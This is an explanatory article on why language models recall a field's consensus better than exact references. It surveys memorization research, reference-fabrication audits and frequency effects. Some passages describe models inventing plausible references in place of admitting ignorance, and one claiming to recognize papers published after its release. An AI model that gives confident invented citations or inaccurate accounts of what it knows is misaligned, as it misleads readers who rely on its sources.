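# Why language models recall general consensus better than specific bibliographic facts

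## What is the difference between recalling a consensus and recalling a reference?

Large language models are the text-producing computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a model answers from memory, with no search tool or supplied document, it can often give a fair account of what researchers in a field believe. It is much less reliable about the papers behind that belief. It may give a real paper the wrong authors or year, or produce a well-formed reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

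A reference is the record that identifies a publication. Its fields are the authors, year, title, venue (the journal or conference), volume, pages and usually an identifier. A corrupted reference points to a real work but has one or more fields wrong, while a fabricated reference points to a work that doesn't exist.

Consensus recall means stating what researchers in a field generally agree on, and any wording with the right meaning counts as correct. Item-level recall means producing a specific detail that must match exactly, such as a surname or a page number. A model that gives a paper's publication year as 2021 instead of 2023 fails at item-level recall, however well it can explain the subject.

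### How a model answers without looking anything up

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, a model that receives "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller values to other words. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the most probable next word is "Charles", and after "Charles" it is "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and much about Darwin.

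The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. Each time, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 37 per parameter.

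Training does not leave a catalogue of papers in the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, last updated in April 2025, describes a model as a large set of numbers with code that interprets them, and adds that models keep no copies of their training data. This is a fair description of the files, but Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) note in *FICTIONALQA* that models can reproduce excerpts of several paragraphs from books and articles. The parameters can therefore contain enough information to rebuild a passage that is not stored in any file. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) offer a better description in *How do language models learn facts?*, where they compare training to lossy compression, which can shrink a photograph by discarding some of its detail.

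A model composes a reference the way it composes any other sentence. It produces a surname, then an initial, then another surname, and each choice depends on all the text so far, including the model's own output. If it gets the first author wrong, it predicts the second author partly from that mistake. After an opening bracket, a four-digit year is likely to follow, and some year will have the highest probability even if training left no trace of the paper. The model never compares the reference with a record of real publications, because it has no such record.

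### Knowing a fact and reciting a sentence

Zucchet and colleagues distinguish between knowledge and memorization in language models. They define knowledge as information from the training data that the model has stored independently of the form in which it appeared, while memorization is tied to a particular piece of training text. For example, a model can know that Paris is the capital of France without having memorized the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" or being able to reproduce any other sentence it learned the fact from.

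Recalling a consensus and recalling a reference call for different tests. To detect verbatim memorization, Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest exactly. To detect what they call factual memorization, they ask the model about a fact that appeared in its training data only inside documents. They report that models very often learn facts without memorizing any document that contains them. They also describe stylistic memorization, in which the output has the form of the training text but different content. A fabricated reference fits that description well, because it has the commas, initials and italics of a real reference but cites a paper that does not exist.

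Recalling a real reference falls somewhere between knowing a fact and remembering exact text. The link between a title and its authors is a fact that can be written in any citation style, but the text within each field has to be exact. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine language models for references in eight citation styles and found that style made no measurable difference. The error rate for each field differed by less than four percentage points between any two styles. This suggests that the models were not simply reciting one memorized line per paper, but the evidence is weak because the training text probably contains references to well-known papers in several styles.

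The form in which a fact appears may also matter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote documents about invented events, mixed them into further training for existing models, and then asked the models about the events. The models improved least when the training material was a bare structured list of the facts, even though the lists formed a smaller set and were therefore repeated more often. Varied documents such as news articles and blog posts worked better. The experiment contained no bibliographies, but reference lists resemble those structured lists. A field's consensus appears in many wordings in introductions, textbooks and lecture notes, while a paper's page numbers appear almost only in reference lists.

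### Gist and verbatim memory in people

Psychologists describe a similar split in human memory. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, defines verbatim memory as memory for surface form, such as exact words and numbers, and gist memory as memory for essential meaning. The distinction comes from psycholinguistics, where researchers assumed that people extract the gist from the exact words and then forget the words. Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, who developed fuzzy-trace theory from the 1990s on, argued instead that people store the two kinds of memory separately and in parallel, so one can be present without the other. In experiments that tested people shortly after they had read a set of sentences, memory for a sentence's meaning was statistically independent of memory for its wording.

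Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, illustrate the theory with a list of trees. Someone reads "pine, oak, willow" and is later asked whether "maple" was on the list. A verbatim trace of the three words supports the correct answer, no, while a gist trace ("the names of a few trees") supports yes, because maple is also a tree. Verbatim traces also become inaccessible sooner, so people come to rely on gist over time. A plausible but wrong co-author in a machine-made reference looks much like the maple, since the name fits the field but was never on the paper.

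This comparison with human memory is only an analogy. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran classic memory experiments on language models and found some human patterns, including false "memories" of related words that were never shown. But the models did not favour the beginning and end of a list as people do, and they had less trouble with nonsense words than people do. More importantly, the study lists were in the prompt, so the results concern memory for text in the prompt rather than text from training. A person's memory for exact wording also fades over days, whereas a trained model's parameters stay the same from one question to the next. "Gist-level" is therefore a convenient label for a kind of answer and does not imply that a model contains two separate memory stores.

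### One paper, field by field

For example, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied how well models answer trivia questions about common and rare facts. One could summarize the paper by saying that models answer better when more of their training documents are relevant to the question, that they are unreliable on obscure facts, or that they do best on facts the web repeats often. Many other sentences would do, and a reader who has never seen the paper might arrive at one of them from general knowledge of the field.

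The reference can't be varied in this way. The table gives the values from the official proceedings record of the paper by Kandpal and colleagues, with a rough judgement of how easily someone who knew only the subject could guess each one.

| Field | Correct value | Could one guess it from the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Nikhil Kandpal, Haikang Deng, Adam Roberts, Eric Wallace, Colin Raffel, in that order | No |
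| Title | Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge | In part: some of the words, not the whole phrase |
| Year | 2023 | To within a few years |
| Conference | 40th International Conference on Machine Learning | Fairly often, since few large conferences publish such work |
| Series and volume | Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, volume 202 | Not from the subject, but it follows from the conference and year |
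| Pages | 15696–15707 | No |

Every paper in the same proceedings has the volume number 202, so a model has many chances to learn it, but the page range belongs to only one paper. The author list is harder to recall than it looks, because even someone who guessed the right five names would still have to put them in the right order, out of 120 possible orders.

The year in a reference can have more than one right value. Kandpal and colleagues first posted the paper as a preprint in November 2022 and posted the conference version in July 2023. A reference with 2022 is correct for the preprint and wrong for the proceedings, so a model trained on both versions has two good candidates. Anyone who grades references has to account for this. Chen and colleagues found that a reference could look partly wrong only because the model had cited a preprint while their database listed the published version,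 so they added a second check by web search to catch such cases.

Their results partly agree with the table. The nine models produced about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics. When a prompt asked for fifteen references at a time, the models got the authors right in only 3 to 13 percent of cases, the year in 22 to 41 percent, the title in 11 to 40 percent and the venue in 13 to 39 percent. Every model did worst on authors. At most 8 percent of references passed as a whole. The models were small by current standards, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the ranking of the fields is more informative than the percentages.

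Guessing alone does not explain how well one model recalled DOIs, the permanent codes that many publishers assign to papers. A DOI contains little or no information about a paper's subject, yet Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produced the right one 54 percent of the time. The other eight models did so between 6 and 30 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had memorized an unusually large number of exact identifiers. If they are right, models can store many arbitrary strings, and the difficulty of recalling a field depends on more than whether a model could infer it.

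### The long tail

Some papers appear in the training text far more often than others. Such unevenness is usually described by Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who studied it in word frequencies. When words are ranked from most to least common, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second word appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

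Suppose that a field has 10,000 papers whose mentions in the training text follow this rule exactly, and that the best-known paper has 10,000 mentions. The tenth paper then has 1,000, the hundredth has 100, the thousandth has ten, and the last has one. The top 100 papers receive more than half of all mentions. The 9,000 papers ranked below 1,000 form the long tail. Each has fewer than ten mentions, and together they receive less than a quarter of the total. Real citation counts follow the rule only loosely, but this general shape is common. Kandpal and colleagues also describe the web as having a long tail of information that appears rarely or only once.

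A consensus can appear often even when each paper behind it is rarely mentioned, because mentions of a shared finding add up across papers, while a page number belongs to only one paper's reference. In the same invented field, the 400 papers from about rank 1,800 to rank 2,200 have around five mentions each. If they all report the same finding and each mention repeats it, the finding appears about 2,000 times, while each reference appears about five times.

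### Candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for the gap, which follows from this arithmetic, is that models recall best what their training text repeats most. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a paper's citation count and the accuracy of the references a model gives. The order of learning may also matter, since Zucchet and colleagues found that models trained on invented biographies learned the overall statistics first and the facts about individuals only after a delay. Storage limits may contribute too, because a fixed number of parameters can hold only so many separate facts. Another possibility is that the parameters hold the reference but a plain question does not bring it out, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) names recall as the bottleneck in its subtitle. Finally, pressure to guess would explain why a model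 that lacks a reference invents one when "I don't know" would be the accurate reply.

Most of these explanations can be true together. Rare facts may be slow to learn and also the first lost when storage is limited, and a model pushed to guess will produce a reference whatever caused the gap. Storage limits and failed access are harder to combine, at least for a single missing reference, because the parameters either contain it or do not.

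## How large is the gap, and is the comparison fair?

An explanation of the gap has to fit its size, which depends a good deal on how one measures it. Recent models answer about four in five specialist exam questions correctly, but between a tenth and more than half of the references they give fail a database check, depending on the model. These figures come from different tests with different marking rules, which may explain part of the contrast.

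### Tests of established knowledge

In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, Dhaimade and Henderson (2026) gave three chatbots the 2024 exam that American dentists take while training as gum specialists. They classed 186 of its 331 multiple-choice questions as general factual knowledge, meaning established principles, definitions and facts that don't depend on a particular study. Overall scores ran from 78 percent for GPT-4.0 to 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.0, and GPT-5.0 got 84 percent when given the questions one at a time. The chatbots averaged about 96 percent on microbiology and 97 percent on biochemistry, but only 71 percent on diagnosis.

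Some of the correct answers may have come from the web rather than the models' memory. Dhaimade and Henderson used the ordinary chat websites at their default settings, told the models to draw on all the knowledge and sources available to them, and did not report turning search off.

*Priced Guidance* (2026) comes closer to testing recall from memory, although it concerns single papers and not a field's consensus. Claude Opus 5 received only the titles of 849 top-ranked papers from a daily list of AI research, dated May 2023 to August 2026, and had to describe each paper's problem, method and findings. Recall was high for papers up to November 2025 and fell sharply for later ones. A good title reveals part of a paper's content, but titles from 2026 presumably reveal as much as titles from 2025. The drop therefore suggests that the model had learned the gist of the earlier papers in training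 and was not just elaborating on their titles.

Tests that supply the papers measure how well a model reads, not what it can recall without the text. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano read 24 full papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer and filled in a long questionnaire about each. Their answers agreed with those of specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with one another.

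### An audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared the references given by ten models in a March 2026 audit. The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and AI, such as "base isolation systems for building structures". One version asked for the most important and influential papers, and another for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Each model had to list at least eight papers with full title, all authors, venue and year, and to cite only papers it was confident existed. Naser ran every prompt three times.

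The audit collected 69,557 references and looked each one up in three scholarly databases: CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The program scored each reference's best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. References scoring 80 or more were classed as confirmed and those scoring 65 to 79 as probable, but in the main results everything below 80 counts as hallucinated.

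| Model | References given | No match at 80 points | No match at 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
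| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

For most of the table, the threshold affects the results more than the model does. Across all ten models, the share of unmatched references falls from 42 percent at a threshold of 80 points to 17 percent at 65. To check the categories, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each. It found all 75 of the confirmed references, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of the lower-scoring ones. Most probable references therefore point to real papers, so the last column is the better estimate of how often a model cites a work that doesn't exist. Only 6 percent of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated had no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication.

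A confirmed reference can still contain serious errors. For the paper by Kandpal and colleagues from the previous section, a reference with the exact title and year but five wrong authors would get 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 points and count as confirmed. Another reference might have the right authors but shorten the title to "Large Language Models Struggle with Long-Tail Knowledge" and give the preprint year, 2022. The title would earn 40 points, because six of the nine distinct words across both titles are shared if "long-tail" counts as one word. The authors would add 20 points and the wrong year presumably none. With 60 points, this reference would count as hallucinated, although a reader could find the paper from it. Venue, volume and page numbers don't affect the score.

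All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent papers. The failure rate was 74 percent for recent papers and 55 percent for influential ones. Naser does not explain why both figures are higher than the overall rate of 42 percent. Some other prompts supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to choose five. If the overall rate includes those answers, it understates the failure rate for recall from memory. In AI, 27 percent of references were unmatched, compared with 50 percent in structural engineering.

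Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics, with explicit instructions not to cite anything, and none of them produced a reference. Naser concludes that requests for references cause the fabrication, but the result mostly shows that the models followed instructions.

Agreement between models, or between runs of the same model, was a much better sign that a reference was real. The databases had a match for 17 percent of the titles that only one model gave and 96 percent of those that three or more models gave. Across three runs of the same model, 29 percent of the references that came up once had a match, compared with 89 percent of those that came up at least twice.

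Newer models do not always do better than older ones. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5. The two GPT-5 models gave only about half as many references as the others, so they may have scored well partly because they left out references they were likely to get wrong.

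### Models from late 2026

Naser left out the largest models. The audit therefore probably understates how well the best models perform, since *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of references improves with model size.

For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Guo tested twenty current models in November 2026, with web search off, to learn whether models that review papers could already recall them. Guo gave the models the titles of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and asked for each paper's first author, among other things. Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 papers and was right every time. This is remarkable because a first author can't be guessed from a paper's subject, and it also shows that the model gave no name when it had no answer. But the first author is only part of the author field in a citation. Claude Opus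 4.6, released in February 2026, reported recognizing papers that first appeared months after its release, so a model's claim to recognize a paper is weak evidence.

Fabricated references also seem to be getting rarer. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026, in Russian) describes how two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited findings about language models' behaviour and reran the original prompts on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever cited works that don't exist. If they answered without search, this is a large improvement on the models in Naser's audit.

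A model that fabricates few references can still get bibliographic details wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. Only 7 percent were fabricated, but fewer than half were correct in all seven fields. ChatGPT-5 gave an error-free list for only 8 percent of the questions. The study used the default version, so search may have helped, which makes the number of references with errors more surprising. There seems to be no comparable field-by-field count for the strongest models of late 2026 with search off.

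### Which fields go wrong

Studies disagree about which bibliographic field is hardest for models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, every model did worst on the author field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that models are most accurate on titles and least accurate on DOIs, and that every model often gets volume and page numbers wrong.

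Much of this disagreement probably comes from which references each study counts. The ranking in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* covers only references to real papers. A checker usually has to find a paper by its title to decide that the reference points to a real one, so references with badly wrong titles drop out before anyone counts the errors. This makes titles look easy to get right. Chen and colleagues counted every reference, including those to papers that don't exist.

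DOI accuracy also varies a great deal between models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of medical references in which only 16 to 20 percent of the DOIs were correct, even for real papers. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave notably more accurate DOIs than all the other models.

Models recall a paper's first author much more easily than its other authors. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 68 partly correct references and marked seven fields in each. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for less-cited papers and began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. The difference between first authors and co-authors would reconcile Guo's result with the low author scores in Chen and colleagues' tests, since a model can get the first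 author right and the full list wrong. *Hierarchical Memorization* also argues that a model produces the year separately, from the general distribution of years, so the year can be wrong even when the title and first author are exact.

The more recent the year a model gives in a reference, the more likely the reference is to be invalid. In *GhostCite* (2026), 28 percent of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, and the share rose steadily to 99 percent for those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to enter the training text, and some appeared after it was collected.

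When a reference is wrong as a whole, its individual parts often look right. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real journals attached to titles they never published, author lists made up of surnames common in the field, and titles that nearly match a real paper's. An expert who checks only whether the names and journal look familiar will miss these errors.

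### How marking changes the gap

Graders often mark consensus answers for meaning, but a page range has to be exactly right. For example, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked models general-knowledge questions without search and allowed up to three sentences per answer. An answer earned full credit if it covered the reference answer and did not contradict it in any important way.

Lucky guesses can also widen the gap. Suppose a test asks a yes-or-no question about the main finding of each of 100 papers, and also asks for a reference with five fields. A model that knows 50 of the findings and guesses the other 50 will get about 25 of those right, so it scores about 75 percent. It also knows each field half of the time, but it never guesses a surname or a page range correctly. If knowing one field is independent of knowing another, its chance of getting all five right is 0.5⁵, or about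 3 percent.

The model knows half of the material in both cases, yet it scores 75 percent on one test and 3 percent on the other. One can remove the effect of luck with a simple correction:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing lowers the yes-or-no score from 0.75 to (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If the grader also marks the reference one field at a time, the reference scores 50 percent too, and there is no gap. In practice the fields are not independent, because a model that knows a famous paper tends to know several of its details, so marking whole references lowers the score less than in this example.

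Correcting for guessing lowers the exam result only slightly. With five options, a guess is right 20 percent of the time, so GPT-5.0's 84 percent becomes 80 percent. Multiple-choice questions are also easier in a way the formula does not correct for, because the model only has to recognize the right answer among the options, whereas it has to produce a reference entirely from memory.

Recognizing a paper and reproducing its text are different tasks. In *PaperScorer* (2026), GPT-5.5 reported remembering many of the test papers, but when it had to continue their abstracts from the titles, the average overlap with the real text was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even two unrelated abstracts would score higher because they share words such as "the" and "of", so GPT-5.5 probably refused to continue most of them. Counting refusals as errors can understate how much a model remembers.

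The comparison can also be biased in the other direction, because a model asked for ten papers on a topic chooses which papers to list. If it knows 50 of a field's 1,000 papers well and lists ten of those, it scores 100 percent. If someone instead asks it for the references for ten papers drawn at random from the field, it will score 5 percent on average. Most audits of references, including Naser's, let the model choose, so they may overstate its knowledge of the literature.

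*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found that none of the tools invented a reference in lists of up to ten cardiology papers. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh place. Nine were on a broad, emerging topic and none were on an established one. These were search tools, so the test doesn't isolate memory, but the pattern is what one would expect if a model first lists the papers it recalls most reliably.

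### Topics with a broad consensus

The lowest fabrication rate comes from topics on which scientists largely agree. A 2025 study by Volk and others found that only 0.6 percent of ChatGPT's academic references on such topics were hallucinated, according to Shao (2025) in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. If this holds more widely, a model that can state a consensus may also be able to name real papers that support it.

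The figure is weak evidence, however. Shao calls it "episodic evidence" and does not say which version of ChatGPT was used, how many references there were, or whether search was on. The rate also covers all hallucinated references together, so it does not show how often ChatGPT gave a real paper the wrong year or co-authors.

Even if the rate is accurate, agreement among scientists may not be its cause. Topics with a broad consensus usually also have famous, widely cited papers. Naser describes a study by Linardon and others in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers could separate the effect of consensus from that of fame by testing disputed topics that have well-known papers.

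### The finding and the reference for the same papers

The fairest comparison would ask a model for both the finding and the reference of each paper. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It draws 1,807 questions from studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes a setting, a cause and an outcome, such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 and its effect on employment. The model has to say whether the study found a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect.

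Lee and colleagues then took 68 of these questions, each from a different paper, and asked the models to identify the paper without search. An answer counted as fully correct if it had the right title, the right journal and at least one right author. The twelve proprietary models averaged 23 percent fully correct answers, and the seven open models averaged less than 1 percent. The proprietary models averaged 73 percent on questions about the findings.

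That 73 percent needs a correction for luck. The table sets chance at 57 percent, rather than the 25 percent that four equally likely answers would give, because most of the studies found positive effects. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 57 percent, apparently by answering "positive" almost every time. Its macro-F1, which averages the scores for the four possible answers, supports this. A model that always says "positive" gets zero for the other three answers, so if 57 percent of the correct answers are positive, its macro-F1 is (2 × 0.57 / 1.57) / 4, or 0.18. Lee and colleagues report the same value for Llama 3.2 1B.

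| Model | Finding correct | Finding, corrected for chance | Title, journal and one author correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 38% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 63% | 14% | 0% |

The correction shrinks the gap for every model and reverses it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which identified papers more reliably than it predicted their findings. The gap remains wide for GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Many models therefore have a gap, but it is not a fixed property of language models. The correction is rough, and the last column comes from only 68 questions. The scoring also leaves out the year and page numbers and requires only one author, so complete references would score lower.

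The lenient rule for authors also affects how the bibliographic fields rank. The proprietary models usually did better on authors than on titles, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found when they marked the whole author field.

The score for findings reflects reasoning as well as memory. An economist who has never read a study can often work out the likely direction of an effect from the study's setting, and so can a model. Lee and colleagues tested this with a related task, in which the model also sees the result of a similar study. The proprietary models' average fell from 78 to 73 percent when the target papers dated from after August 2025 and so were less likely to be in the training data. The two sets of papers differed in other ways, but the small drop suggests that reasoning accounts for much of the score.

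If both abilities depended on remembering the paper, a model should do better on the findings of papers it can name. Lee and colleagues found no consistent link between the two, and add that a model may remember a finding without being able to identify its source. Dhaimade and Henderson also asked GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 to support their exam answers with citations. Correct answers were no more likely than incorrect ones to come with a valid citation. The share of critically wrong citations, which includes real but unrelated sources, was 6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.0. For GPT-5.0, it was 52 percent when the model received the whole exam at once and 32 percent when the questions came one at a time, though the paper attributes the second figure to GPT-4.0, apparently by mistake. GPT-5.0's exam scores in the two formats were much closer, at 78 and 84 percent.

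Models can sometimes do the reverse and name a paper without knowing its main result. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) contains research tasks based on published laboratory studies. With all tools off, GPT-6.1 Sol named the source study for four tasks, DeepSeek-flash for two and Qwen3.8-Max for one, but none of them could recall what any source had concluded. These are only seven cases, and a study's conclusion is much more specific than a field's consensus.

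None of these studies tests models on both a field's consensus and complete references to the papers behind it. Lee and colleagues ask about the results of individual studies, and the exam by Dhaimade and Henderson may have involved search. A better test would fix the list of papers in advance, turn search off, ask the same models for the consensus and every part of each reference, and correct both scores for chance. No such study appears to exist, so it is unclear how much of the measured gap comes from memory and how much arises because a model can often work out a consensus by reasoning but can't work out a page number.

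## Does a model recall better what appears more often in its training data?

Frequency is the simplest explanation for the gap and the most tested. Researchers can count how often the answer to a trivia question occurs in the training text, but they usually have to estimate how often a reference occurs from its citation count. Models do much better on common facts than on rare ones in both kinds of test.

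### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal and colleagues ran one of the first large tests based on real counts. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Searching for one particular sentence would miss most mentions of a fact, since documents can express it in many ways.

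The count has four steps:

1. A program called an entity linker goes through the training text and attaches a fixed identifier to each person, place or thing it recognizes, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person.
2. For each identifier, the program stores a list of the documents that mention it.
3. The linker processes each question and its accepted answers in the same way. The program selects the most common entity among the answers, and then the entity in the question that appears most often in the same documents as that answer.
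4. The number of documents on both lists is the question's count of relevant documents. Questions with a count of zero are left out, because a zero usually means that the linker made a mistake.

The method is approximate because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer its question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

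Even with this noise, accuracy clearly rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. The same trend appeared in smaller models, in a second model family and in a second set of questions.

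Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also looked at human answers. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. But the people had the source text in front of them, so their results show only that the questions were not confusing, not that the facts are equally easy to remember.

Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the subject of a question, or only its answer. These simpler counts no longer predicted accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The text that helps a model is text that connects the two. The same probably applies to papers, so a model could see an author's name thousands of times without learning that the author wrote a particular paper.

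### Removing the documents

To test whether relevant documents cause correct answers or only correlate with them, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then took 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30 percent of the collection), and trained a second model of the same size on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models differed little because the first had already done badly.

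This is good evidence of a causal link, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, and the comparison covered only questions whose documents were missing. Including some unaffected questions would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The experiment also compared training on all of the relevant documents with training on none, so it does not show how far accuracy would fall after training on half of them.

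The way models learn makes it plausible that repetition in the training data causes better recall. In their survey of research on rare facts, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected adjustment to a model's parameters for a given fact is proportional to the fact's frequency. A rare fact gets only a few adjustments, and training on more common material often overwrites them.

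### Popular and obscure subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, which are easier to obtain than document counts. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of relation, such as the author of a book or the director of a film. GPT-3 answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly, but only 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 percent and one with 20 billion scored 16 percent, so the larger size made little difference.

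Popularity mattered most when the answer was hard to guess. Models were good at naming a subject's country whether or not the subject was popular, probably because names often give a hint. When asked for a colour, they tended to give a common one such as red. But they were good at naming directors only when the subject was popular.

This helps explain why models recall consensus better than references. A model can often guess a consensus, much as it can guess a country from a name, but to list a paper's authors it depends more on having seen them together with the title.

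### Do newer models still show the effect?

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, repeated the counting method on newer open models, including OLMo 2 with up to 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2's training text is public, so they could count entity mentions in a sample of it. Every model whose training text they could examine was more accurate about entities that appeared more often.

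Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each entity appeared under a particular name. For example, the footballer Pelé can also appear as Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Mentions under other names still correlated with higher accuracy after they accounted for how common the name in the question was. The remaining correlation was small, falling from 0.13 in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.06 in the largest. But it measures only what the other names add, so it understates the overall effect of frequency.

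If mentions under different names add up, mentions of a finding in different words may too. That would give a consensus a large advantage. Nishida and colleagues did not test this directly.

Models also tend to give better references on topics with more publications. *Predictable Confabulations* tested 38 models by having them list ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. In 37 of the models, reference quality rose with the number of publications, with a median correlation of 0.55. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost no correlation because it did well on most topics, but it still scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

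Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The study therefore combines frequency and model size in a single formula.

Frequency may also affect what a model can learn later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes experiments that further trained existing models on updated facts. How often an entity had appeared in the original training data was the best predictor of whether a model learned or kept the new facts about it. Models learned hardly anything new about rare entities. They learned new facts about common ones but soon lost much of what they had learned.

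### A replication with two exceptions

In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated a 2023 study by Yu and others in which the prompt states something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital. A model can give the answer it learned in training, Warsaw, or the one in the prompt. In 17 of the 31 models, the answer from training was clearly more common for countries that people write about often. The researchers reported that this frequency effect had disappeared in two fairly large models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

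This experiment measures whether a model follows the prompt or its training data when the two disagree, so a model that answers "London" may still be able to recall that the capital is Warsaw. When the prompt contained no false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters generally named the right capital at least 85 percent of the time. The two exceptions are therefore weak evidence about whether frequency affects accuracy.

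The answers may also have varied too little for frequency to explain much. With the standard wording, Qwen3-14B gave the capital it had learned in 0.0 percent of cases and Qwen3-32B in 2.1 percent. A model that nearly always repeats the capital given in the prompt will do so whether the country is common or rare in its training data. When the prompt introduced the capital with the words "Of course", both models gave the learned answer about 95 percent of the time.

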